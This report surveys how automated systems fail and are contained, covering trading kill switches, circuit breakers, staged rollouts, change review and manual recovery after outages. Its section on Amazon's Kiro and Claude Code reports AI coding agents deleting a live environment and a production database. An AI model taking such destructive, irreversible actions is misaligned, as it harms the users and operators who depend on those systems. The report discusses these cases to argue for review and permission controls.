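After the incident, Citigroup returned the threshold to 5%, added a $4 billion basket limit in London and cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million. The changes took less than two weeks, which suggests that the gaps had been harder to notice than to close. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million.

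### What trading rules require

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital thresholds, orders with an obviously wrong price or size, and apparent duplicates. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The rule already applied to Knight in 2012. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the order-sending program malfunctioned.

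EU rules are more specific. They require trading firms to have a kill switch and a limit on repeated executions, which disables an algorithm after a set number of executions until a designated person turns it back on. A limit like this could have stopped Knight's program. Firms must also generate monitoring alerts within five seconds of a problem. At Knight's average rate of loss, a firm would lose about $850,000 in five seconds, before anyone had read the alert, so an alert cannot replace an automatic block. Before a firm can send an order that its controls have blocked, its risk staff must check the order and a designated person must authorise it. The UK has kept a version of these rules, including the kill switch, as the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys explains.

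Recent findings by supervisors suggest that most firms now have the basic controls but do not always manage them well. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. Many ran the checks on their own servers, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. But some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand them well. The sample was small and did not include big banks such as Citigroup.

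European supervisors ran a similar exercise after the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which coincided with Citigroup's order. They found that most firms had built controls into their trading, but practices varied and were not always robust. The resulting guidance, ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm after they change a threshold, an alert or the logic of a kill switch. A firm that buys an algorithm from a supplier should be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

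For trading systems that use AI, ESMA also suggests retesting after a firm retrains or modifies a machine-learning component. It warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. Trading systems that meet the legal definition of AI must also comply with the EU's AI Act. A cap on the value or number of orders works equally well whether AI or fixed rules produced them. Sensible thresholds for unusual behaviour are harder to set when retraining can change what is usual, so firms should rely mainly on limits based on what they can afford to lose.

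### The Flash Crash and a five-second pause

A firm's internal limits cannot deal with a failure that arises from many firms trading with each other. On 6 May 2010, US share prices and share-index futures fell by about 5% in five minutes, then recovered most of the loss within about ten minutes. During the recovery, the prices of hundreds of individual shares and funds collapsed, some to a penny or less, before rebounding.

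The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. It begins at 2:32 p.m., when an investment firm started to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The firm had limited its rate of selling, but it had tied the limit to trading volume, which its own selling could increase.

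Meanwhile, offers to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to about 1,000 by about 2:45. At 2:45:28 a circuit breaker at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. According to IFM (2011), a training body for the futures industry, the circuit breaker is intended to prevent a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

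The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), said the pause and its other automatic controls had worked as designed. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee agreed the pause had worked well but thought five seconds could be too short after major news. The timing is good evidence that the pause helped, although the price might have recovered without it.

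The pause did not apply to shares, and many of them fell furthest after the futures had begun to recover. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech describing the investigation, SEC adviser Berman (2010) blames this partly on the trading firms' own stops. Many firms had pulled out when they reached a loss or risk limit, or when prices moved so fast that they suspected a data error. Each stop made sense for the firm, but together they left few buyers. Procter & Gamble shares were down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later, though Berman estimates that about $25 million of purchases would have prevented the further fall.

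The SEC responded with a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares on all exchanges if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. About a dozen stocks triggered a pause in the first few months. US exchanges later replaced the rule with moving price bands, which prevent trades outside a set range. The bands pause a stock only if its price stays at the edge of the range for 15 seconds, so a brief error is less likely to halt trading.

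Researchers still disagree about what caused the crash. The large seller cannot fully explain it, because it sold about half of its contracts after 2:45, while futures prices were recovering. According to the staff report, the sale contributed by changing how others traded. High-frequency traders are also often blamed, but Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, found that these traders' pattern of trading in the futures market did not change as prices fell. This suggests that they did not start the crash, although they did not prevent it either. Albert Menkveld's research, which the broker Themis Trading quotes, can be read as showing that the crash came from interactions among traders and not from any one of them. Some of the data for that research came from the seller whom others had blamed.

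In 2015 US authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, of contributing to the crash with large orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to placing such orders, but a millisecond-by-millisecond reconstruction of the market found it highly unlikely that they caused the crash. The dispute matters less for designing a circuit breaker than for deciding whom to punish or what to ban, because a circuit breaker responds to the fall in price whatever the cause.

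### When traders rush to beat the halt

The main argument against circuit breakers is that they can cause the panic they are meant to prevent. If investors expect trading to halt soon, they have a reason to sell first, and their selling pushes the price towards the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock markets in January 2016. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the markets for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5% in the early afternoon and reached 7% within a few minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening and reached 7% about two minutes after the pause ended. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

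The breaker probably made the selling faster, but investors had other reasons to sell. They were worried about the economy and a falling currency, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Shares also kept falling after the breaker was removed, and the Shanghai index ended the month down by more than a fifth. The two thresholds were certainly too close together. After a 5% fall, investors who waited out the pause knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day.

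*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general mathematical model, in which prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold for a trading halt, making a halt more likely. The paper's data on actual trading support this. In the model, circuit breakers can leave investors better off if much of the trading is irrational speculation, but worse off if people mostly trade to reduce their risks.

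The US experience has been better. The S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days in March 2020, and each fall halted trading for 15 minutes. The index did not reach the next threshold, 13%, on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The group was judging its own industry's system, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without the halts, but the contrast with China suggests that the gap between thresholds matters a good deal.

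A magnet effect can only occur if someone can see the stop coming and gain by acting first. This is a serious concern for markets, and would be for a bank that announced a withdrawal limit. A cap on how many benefit payments a program may suspend doesn't carry this risk, because recipients cannot bring the cap nearer by rushing. The better objection for systems like that is that a stop may itself do harm, as when robotaxis waited at dark intersections in San Francisco.

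### Testing a stop under load

A stop that works when volume is low may fail in an emergency, because the surge that makes it necessary can also slow it down. Knight's monitoring screen fell behind for this reason. EU rules already require trading firms to test their systems at twice the highest volume of the past six months. This test shows whether a system can keep running, so firms also need to check whether they can stop it at that volume.

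To test the stop, the operator can connect a copy of the system to a simulated exchange, run it at twice its peak volume and introduce a fault that makes it repeat its orders. The operator then measures the time from when the system crosses the limit to when the exchange accepts its last order. This includes both the delay in detecting the problem and the time during which orders already in transit are still accepted. At the average rate of Knight Capital's failure, each second of delay meant nearly 1,500 more trades and $170,000 more in losses. At that rate, a firm that could tolerate a loss of $1 million would have to stop the system within about six seconds.

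The test should cover the whole path from the person entering an order to the exchange. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time, which could not show how an erroneous order would pass from one to the next. The test should also include missing data. If a limit cannot calculate the size of an order, it should block the order, whereas Citigroup's system only displayed a warning that it had no total. Engineers should also try the kill switch with the main network overloaded, because a stop command may get stuck in the same queue as the orders it is meant to cancel.

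An operator can estimate how often each limit would cause a false stop by replaying its busiest legitimate days and counting the trips. If a limit trips every week, staff will probably start raising it or approving exceptions without much thought. Some of the trading firms that the FCA reviewed keep adding new periods of market stress to their test data, which helps keep the thresholds realistic.

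The staff need testing as well, preferably on a holiday when the covering team is in charge. The operator should record how long they take to notice the alert, find someone with the authority to stop the system, and stop it. Staff should also practise restarting the system, because they will hesitate to stop it if they are unsure how to restart it.

A simulation can still differ from the real system. Trading firms often check a new algorithm by sending small pilot orders to a live market, and they could test a kill switch similarly. A firm would place a few small orders at prices where they are unlikely to trade, use the switch, and ask the exchange whether any orders remain. The exchange's answer is better evidence than the firm's own screen, which may show an order as cancelled when it is still live.

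## Checking changes before they reach the whole system

Limits and kill switches reduce the harm from a fault that has already occurred. Operators can also prevent many faults by checking changes before release, because changes often introduce them. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) attributes roughly 70% of the company's outages to changes in a live system. That figure comes from one company, but several of the failures described so far also followed changes. Knight Capital's program went wrong on the first morning of a new trading scheme, and Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses after a software release.

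A system that has run for a year has already met most of the conditions it will meet tomorrow, and its engineers have fixed much of what broke. After a change, some of that experience no longer applies, and the change can also expose an old fault. Microsoft's cloud office services failed worldwide for about a day on 12 November 2026. Roda reports in *When nobody checks the work* that Microsoft's early explanation was that a capacity upgrade had introduced a fault, which had no effect until a later network change exposed it.

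An operator can use six safeguards when it changes a system:

1. Test the change on a copy of the system, together with the older equipment it has to work with, and with something else already broken.
2. Have somebody who did not make the change approve it. That person needs the authority to refuse.
3. Give whoever makes the change, whether a person or a program, permission to alter only the part concerned.
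4. Release the change to a small share of the system first and widen it only if nothing breaks. This is a staged rollout.
5. Set a threshold, such as a number of crashes, at which the release stops automatically and the system returns to the previous version. This is an automatic rollback.
6. Keep a backup that does not share the changed part.

Testing, approval and narrow permissions keep bad changes out. The other safeguards limit the damage when one gets through.

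### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on computers in airlines, banks and hospitals. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update with an ordinary software fault, unrelated to AI, that crashed Windows machines around the world. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

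The update was a file of rules for detecting attacks. The rules referred to 21 inputs, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the last input, so the program had never needed to read it. The new file required a particular value, so the program tried to read an input that did not exist and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker was also written for 21 inputs, so it did not detect the mismatch and passed the file.

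CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent rule files to all customers at once to protect them quickly against new attacks. A staged rollout therefore has to cover data and settings as well as programs.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. The file affected about 109,000 machines a minute on average. If the company had first sent it to a random 1% of those machines and waited, the file would have affected 85,000.

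The length of the wait between stages matters as much as the percentage of machines in each stage. If CrowdStrike had widened the release after half an hour and still taken 78 minutes to notice and withdraw the file, the first stage would have achieved very little. Crashes are easy to count automatically, so a threshold of, for example, 100 crashes could probably have stopped the release within minutes. A rollback would have done less for the machines that had already crashed, because many of them could not stay on long enough to download the corrected file and somebody had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike now releases its rule files in stages too, and gives customers more control over when they receive them.

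### What a first stage can miss

A staged rollout works best for faults that appear quickly and on most machines. If a fault affects one machine in 10,000, a first stage of 85,000 machines would produce eight or nine failures, but a trial on 1,000 machines would have about a 10% chance of producing any. An operator that wants a 95% chance of seeing such a fault needs about 30,000 machines in the first stage.

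Waymo's school-bus defect would have been much harder to catch by releasing the software to a few cars first. The first known case came 33 days after the release, with the whole fleet on the road. If only 1% of the cars had received the release, they would have needed about nine years to drive as far as the fleet did in those 33 days. One case is a poor guide to the true rate, but no company would wait even a tenth as long. For rare and dangerous situations, the operator has to create them in a test, for example by simulating thousands of encounters with stopped school buses.

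Staging also works only if a fault in the first stage does not spread. In November 2026, work on a single router halted air traffic across the United States.

### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, depends on a telecommunications network that its contractor L3Harris owns and operates. The network carries voice and flight data, according to Airways Magazine's *Explained*. L3Harris has been replacing the copper lines with fibre, site by site, and has finished more than 70% of the work.

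On 21 October an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install a new router at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas. He returned on 13 November and had trouble again, because the main fibre line had a fault he did not know about. He forced the installation through. This set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line, and the signals then spread across the network. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford described the second visit and its effects to a House subcommittee on 1 December, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

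*New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports the FAA's figures. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, 17 of the 22 en route centres, which direct long-distance flights, became unstable. The network was receiving roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, more than its ageing equipment could handle. The government halted departures nationwide, and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked El Dorado and a second site, in Amarillo, Texas.

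Stopping departures was a reasonable safe state because an aircraft on the ground does not need a controller to keep it away from others. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that aircraft already in the air landed safely using established procedures (Bohrer and D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights thousands of miles*). Even so, the FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, though it said the stop did not directly cause all of them. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026) reports more than 18,000 cancellations over three days, affecting over 1.5 million passengers.

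Officials did not link the failure to AI, but some suspicion was natural because the FAA had expanded an AI air traffic planning system nationwide three days earlier.

The companies and officials involved explain the flood differently. Bedford gives a "bad installation" as the preliminary root cause in ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). Duffy told senators a day later that L3Harris had misconfigured the router, which sent data round in a loop, and monitored the network poorly. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre. Juniper, which made the new router, says the router worked as the installer had configured it.

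| Explanation | Who gives it | Check that might have caught the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The technician forced an installation through on a faulty line | Bedford | Test the line first, and require a second person's approval after a failed attempt |
| The router had the wrong settings | Duffy and Juniper | Have another engineer compare the settings with the approved design |
| Two types of router could not work together | L3Harris | Connect both types in a laboratory, then make one of the lines fail |
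| Nobody traced the flood quickly enough | Duffy | Isolate any site automatically when it sends too many messages |

These explanations matter for deciding who should pay, but more than one could be true. An unstable line could have triggered a weakness that appeared only when those two routers exchanged messages under those settings. L3Harris says it had spent years testing the network's hardware and software. It may well have tested the routers thoroughly on working lines but never on one that kept failing.

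The failed attempt in October was probably the best chance to prevent the outage. It showed that something at the site was different from what the technician expected, and there were three weeks to find out what. None of the accounts mentions anyone reviewing that failure before the second attempt. A simple rule would be that nobody may override a failed installation alone.

L3Harris had also been working in stages, in a sense, and says it has moved thousands of sites and connections to fibre, largely without interrupting service. But every site could send messages to the rest of the network, so a fault at one site could still reach most of the en route centres. A limit on how many messages a router may send, like the limits on trading programs, might have confined the disruption to Arkansas. After the outage, the FAA switched off the function involved on more than 60 other Juniper routers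 and stopped installing more of them.

The FAA's backup communications did not help because, as Roda reports, they ran on the same network. According to Bedford, a backup line even carried the flood. If the FAA had kept a second route with another supplier and different routers, some of the centres could probably have continued working. A second network is expensive, but the FAA could start with the links that controllers need most.

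The government had little independent knowledge of the work. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that Duffy acknowledged the FAA's oversight of L3Harris was "not to the level we should have". Senator Tammy Duckworth told him that managing change requires an agency to supervise its contractors at every step. Duffy answered that people with the necessary technical skills were hard to find. The FAA now plans to bring in another company to monitor L3Harris.

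Duffy also said that L3Harris had refused to hand over its network logs, which L3Harris disputes. An agency should secure the right to such records in its contract. Duffy's department has asked its inspector general to investigate how L3Harris tested the equipment, controlled the quality of the installation and monitored the network, so the findings may change. The FAA had reason to watch such work closely, because in 2009 a technician from Harris, a predecessor of L3Harris, misconfigured a router and delayed 820 flights.

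### Hurried patches for flaws that AI had found

The following week, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages, and an internal communications system failed at the US National Security Agency. Several people blamed patches, software changes that close security flaws. AI models had been finding such flaws much faster than before, and technical staff were hurrying to fix them before attackers with similar models could use them.

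Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to both the NSA and the bank outages. The *Washington Sun* reported that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same thing. Crosscheck's fact-check, *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the* (2026), called the newspaper's report misleading, noting that it relied on three anonymous sources and that official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted their account.

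Six days later, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said publicly that this kind of patching was behind recent banking glitches, according to Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*. The explanation is therefore fairly credible for Bank of America, although a bank would rather blame its security work than neglect. It is weaker for JPMorgan and the NSA, whose own statements suggest other causes, and it does not fit the ground stop. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin offered a vaguer version, that new technology had overwhelmed very old computer systems. He was 98% certain that there had been no cyberattack, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*. That headline goes too far, because even if the patching explanation is right, people decided how fast to install the fixes for the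 flaws AI found.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that attackers can exploit known flaws, so staff don't always have time to test every update. A staged rollout increases this risk because most machines stay exposed during the first stage.

An operator can estimate how long it is worth waiting between the first stage of a patch and the rest. Suppose a bank thinks that attackers have a 1% chance each day of using a certain flaw, which would cost it $10 million. Leaving 99% of its machines unpatched then costs $99,000 a day on average. Suppose the patch also has a 2% chance of breaking the payment system, which would cost $20 million if the bank had patched every machine but $200,000 if it had patched only 1% of them. Staging saves 2% of the difference, or $396,000, so it is worth waiting up to four days. If attackers were already using the flaw and the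 daily risk was 20%, it would be worth waiting less than five hours. These estimates will be rough, but using them is better than releasing every patch at the same speed.

Steinhauer expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying flaws. Until then there may be more outages. The top US intelligence official has told Americans to expect them as companies and agencies replace ageing systems, according to Claims Journal's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages as Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026).

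### How much time reviewers have

Reviewers can receive more patches than they have time to check. Three reviewers who each work eight hours a day have 1,440 minutes between them, or 24 minutes per patch if they receive 60 patches a day. If they receive 400, they have 3.6 minutes for each, which may be enough to read a description of the patch but hardly enough to find out which other systems it affects. The company would need 20 reviewers to keep spending 24 minutes on each patch.

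Even if reviews stayed equally good, installing more patches would cause more outages. If one patch in 1,000 breaks something important, a company that installs 60 a day will have at least one such failure on about one day in 17. At 400 patches a day, it will have one on about one day in three. Finding the faulty patch will also take longer. If the company installs all 400 together and something fails, engineers who rule out half of the remaining patches at a time may need nine rounds to find the faulty one.

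Hiring is one answer. Bank of America disclosed in October that it had taken on 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. But more people installing patches means more patches to check, so a company has to add checkers too.

It would be better to review patches according to their risk. The three reviewers could spend 24 minutes on each of the 40 patches that affect payments or customer records, which would take two-thirds of their day. That leaves 80 seconds for each of the other 360, too little for a real review. For those patches, the company should rely on automatic tests, a staged rollout and automatic rollback, and the reviewers can spend the rest of the day investigating whatever fails in the first stage. This approach accepts some small failures to avoid large ones. It works only if the company can reliably tell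 which patches are dangerous, and the unrecorded connections common in old systems can make this hard.

AI can also do some of the reviewing. It can read 400 patches as carefully as 60, and could trace connections that a tired person would miss. But if the same model writes and checks a patch, both steps may rest on the same wrong assumption, as CrowdStrike's file and its checker did. A different model or a test on real equipment gives more independent evidence.

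### The dispute over Amazon's AI agent

An interruption at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025 raised the question of whether changes made by AI need different checks. The *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes. According to Reuters' summary of the report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (the servers, settings and data that a service runs on), and a system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours. The newspaper also reported at least one other outage that month involving Amazon's AI tools.

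Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers enquired about it. The interruption was far smaller than Amazon's global outage that October. Amazon called the report of a second event "entirely false".

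The accounts of the Cost Explorer interruption are largely compatible. The *Financial Times* described what the agent did, and Amazon explained why it was able to do it. Amazon's statement does not mention Kiro, so it neither confirms nor denies the deletion. If both accounts are right, the agent made a bad decision and somebody had given it permission to act on it. Amazon is right that a careless engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But an engineer who knew customers were using the service would probably have hesitated before deleting it. People also tend to give an agent broad permissions so that it can work without interrupting them.

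Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the systems that customers use. This is sensible whichever account is correct. If the agent chose badly, a second engineer could reject the deletion before it ran. If the permissions were too broad, the second engineer could notice that before anyone used them. The reviewer can recognize that a change would take down a live service without knowing whether a person or an AI proposed it.

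Peer review would also have helped in a smaller case. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to update a website when it deleted the live database, which held years of course data. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, explains that a setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff, and said that he had removed safety checks by letting the agent make and carry out the changes from start to finish. Claude Code can ask for permission before certain actions, but some programmers turn these requests off to save time. A reasonable compromise is to let an agent make reversible changes alone and require approval for anything that deletes data or a live service. Permissions should enforce this rule so it does not depend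 on the agent following instructions.

A reviewer will not catch every error. In March 2026, Amazon's staff met to discuss several outages on its shopping website. Amazon says that only one involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the outage that involved AI tools, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A colleague who checked the advice against the same wiki would have approved it. CNBC reported that an internal document for the meeting originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

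An Amazon engineer told Nolan anonymously that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". A single anonymous remark doesn't show how common this is. Amazon could find out by testing its reviewers with planted errors.

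## Restoring service by hand when the automation fails

Some faults get past every check and automatic limit, and people then have to get the system running again. They need to understand how it works and have tools that don't depend on it. Written procedures mean they don't have to improvise, and stored data can give them more time to fix the fault. For example, if a benefits agency's software fails on payday, the agency could repeat last month's payments, most of which would be correct.

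If the repair takes longer than the stored data lasts, the operator needs a manual fallback, a way to keep an essential service going by hand while the automation is down. This service is nearly always reduced, because people are slower than the software they replace. Clerks who can process only 100 of the day's 2,000 claims need to know in advance which to take first.

Since 2023, engineers have had to restore a cloud platform, an air traffic system and the electricity grids of two countries. Investigators and operators traced these failures to ordinary software and equipment, not to AI.

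### Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other organisations. Late on 19 October 2025, its database service DynamoDB became unreachable in Northern Virginia, and the many other AWS services that depend on it began to fail. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the problem to the automation that maintains DynamoDB's internet address records.

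To connect to DynamoDB, a computer looks up the service's name in these records, which list the numerical addresses of machines that can respond. A program called the planner monitors those machines and regularly writes a new plan for sharing the traffic among them. A second program, the enactor, applies the plan to the records. AWS ran three independent copies of the enactor in separate locations so that if one broke, the others could continue.

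Shortly before 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, one enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but it did not check again. While it ran, the planner produced many newer plans, and another enactor quickly applied one of them. The slow enactor then overwrote this new plan with its old one. At the same moment, the faster enactor began its usual clean-up, deleting plans much older than the one it had just applied. These included the old plan now in use, and deleting it removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in the region.

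The automation could not repair the damage because deleting the active plan had left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented any enactor from applying another plan. Engineers had to correct the records by hand.

| Pacific time | Event | Time since the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's addresses disappeared | – |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identified the address records as the source | 50 minutes |
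| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes restored internal tools that the engineers needed | 1 hour 27 minutes |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finished restoring the addresses | 2 hours 37 minutes |
| 2:20 p.m. | AWS declared the disruption over | 14 hours 32 minutes |

The engineers' tools had partly depended on the service they were trying to repair. AWS's support centre switched to another region as designed, but a faulty response from an account system stopped customers from opening support cases until 2:40 a.m.

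### The twelve hours after the repair

More than four-fifths of the outage came after the engineers restored the addresses. Most of the delay involved EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. A management program holds a lease on each physical server and uses DynamoDB to confirm it every few minutes. While DynamoDB was down, the leases gradually expired. Virtual machines already running continued to work, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

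When DynamoDB returned, the management program tried to set up leases on a very large number of servers at once. The work took so long that attempts timed out before they finished and the program queued new ones, a condition AWS calls congestive collapse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program can set up 1,000 leases a minute and that an attempt expires after five minutes. If 3,000 servers need leases, the last one waits three minutes and they all succeed. If 60,000 need them at once, only the first 5,000 succeed. If the program then works through the 55,000 expired attempts, the new attempts behind them expire as well, and it makes no more progress. Engineers who cleared the queue and admitted 1,000 servers a minute would finish in an hour.

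AWS's engineers eventually did something similar, but they had no established procedure for this kind of failure and first tried several other measures, taking care not to make things worse. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting the incoming work and restarting some of the machines that ran the management program, which cleared their queues. All the servers had leases again by 5:28. The engineers had spent nearly two hours looking for a method that then took 74 minutes, so a tested procedure might have saved much of the search time.

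During the recovery, new virtual machines went into service before their network settings had arrived, so automatic health checks sometimes failed on equipment that was working. The automation then took that equipment out of service, which left some customers with too little capacity. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 the engineers switched off this automatic failover, and the healthy equipment came back into use. They switched the failover on again at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered.

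Failover, a safeguard built for a few broken machines, had done harm when the checks themselves were unreliable, so AWS is adding a rate limit on the capacity that a load balancer, which spreads traffic across machines, can remove in such a failover. The limit gives people time to notice a mistaken failover while most of the equipment is still in use. AWS also switched off the planner and enactors worldwide until it could fix them, and is building tests of how the lease program recovers. Its existing large-scale tests of that program evidently had not revealed how it would behave after a long interruption.

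### One flight plan and the UK's air traffic system

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, a single flight plan stopped the system that processes flight plans for NATS, the main UK air traffic control company. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel appointed by the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, explains how the failure happened.

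The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris and followed all the international rules. NATS's software had to find where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. It selected the waypoint DVL, for Deauville in France, because the same code appeared in the airline's original plan. But in that plan DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the software calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before it entered. The program shut itself down to avoid passing corrupt data to controllers.

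The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down too, so both systems had stopped within about 20 seconds. They had separate power supplies and stood in separate rooms, which protected against equipment failure, but they ran the same software. The US ground stop of 2026 exposed a similar weakness, since the backup communications used the same network as the main ones.

NATS learned in 2024 that the original 2018 version of the software could have set the plan aside for a person and continued with the others. The supplier left out the necessary check when it rewrote the program in 2021. The panel thought the system should have been able to isolate a plan it could not process.

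### Four hours of stored data

Without the software, NATS still had processed flight data for the next four hours on controllers' computers, and staff could type in more by hand. The software handled about 800 plans an hour at busy times, while staff at the seven available terminals could manage about 60.

The stored data also became less accurate as aircraft changed their speed, route or height. Staff therefore spent most of their effort updating the data for flights already in the air, and NATS estimates that after about two hours they can no longer keep up with the changes. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, and to 30 an hour from 13:00. Nobody reported a safety incident resulting from the failure, so the manual fallback achieved its main purpose, although it could not keep most flights running.

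The repair took longer than the stored data lasted, mainly because the right experts became involved late. The engineer on site tried restarting the software. A more specialised engineer was on call at home because of the holiday. After remote attempts failed, that engineer needed an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart. NATS contacted its own design expert more than three hours after the failure. It first spoke to the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, at 12:39, seven minutes after the stored data ran out.

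The supplier found the solution within about half an hour. The troublesome flight plan was still at the front of a queue in another system, which sent it again every time the engineers reconnected the flight-planning software. The software worked once the engineers had moved the plan, and automatic processing resumed at 14:27, nearly six hours after the failure. NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

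If NATS had called the supplier at 9:32, an hour after the failure, and the rest of the work had taken the same time, automatic processing would have resumed at about 11:20, more than an hour before the stored data ran out. The diagnosis might have taken longer after an earlier call, because NATS's engineers had ruled out several causes by 12:39. Even so, a rule to call the supplier after the first failed restart would have been a simple precaution.

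The other remedies cost more. NATS estimated that keeping specialised engineers on site at all times would require 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel put the total cost of the failure at £75 million to £100 million, so full cover would pay for itself only if it prevented such a failure every four to nine years. The panel suggested covering the busy summer months instead. It also accepted NATS's argument against hiring about 200 people to type in flight plans, partly because so much manual entry would introduce dangerous errors.

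The CAA estimated that more than 700,000 passengers were affected. Airlines cancelled the flights of about 300,000 of them and delayed another 95,000 by over three hours. Some did not complete their journeys until the following weekend. One parent had to settle a four-year-old to sleep on an airport floor. NATS stopped its emergency calls with airlines and airports at 15:00, when the software was working again but aircraft and crews were still in the wrong places.

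### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, nearly 60 million people lost power when the mainland grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the investigation for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to several interacting weaknesses in how Spain controlled voltage. People's opportunities to help differed greatly before, during and after the collapse.

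| Phase | How long it lasted | What operators could do |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable grid | About 30 minutes | Connect lines, reduce exports and switch voltage equipment by hand |
| Collapse | 27 seconds | Nothing by hand; only automatic protection was fast enough |
| Restoration | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain | Restart power stations and reconnect the grid in steps |

Power and frequency began to swing across the grid at about 12:03 and again at about 12:19. Operators in Spain and France followed their agreed procedure, which included connecting more lines and reducing the flow of electricity between the two countries. This calmed the swings but raised the voltage. The voltage was still within its permitted range at that point, so following the procedure was reasonable. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) concludes that operators should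 look for unintended effects of established procedures as the grid changes.

Spain's operators had to connect reactors, which lower the voltage, by hand. They had disconnected some when the voltage was low during the swings. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest. They also couldn't see in real time the gap between the voltage support they needed and what power stations were providing, according to pv magazine.

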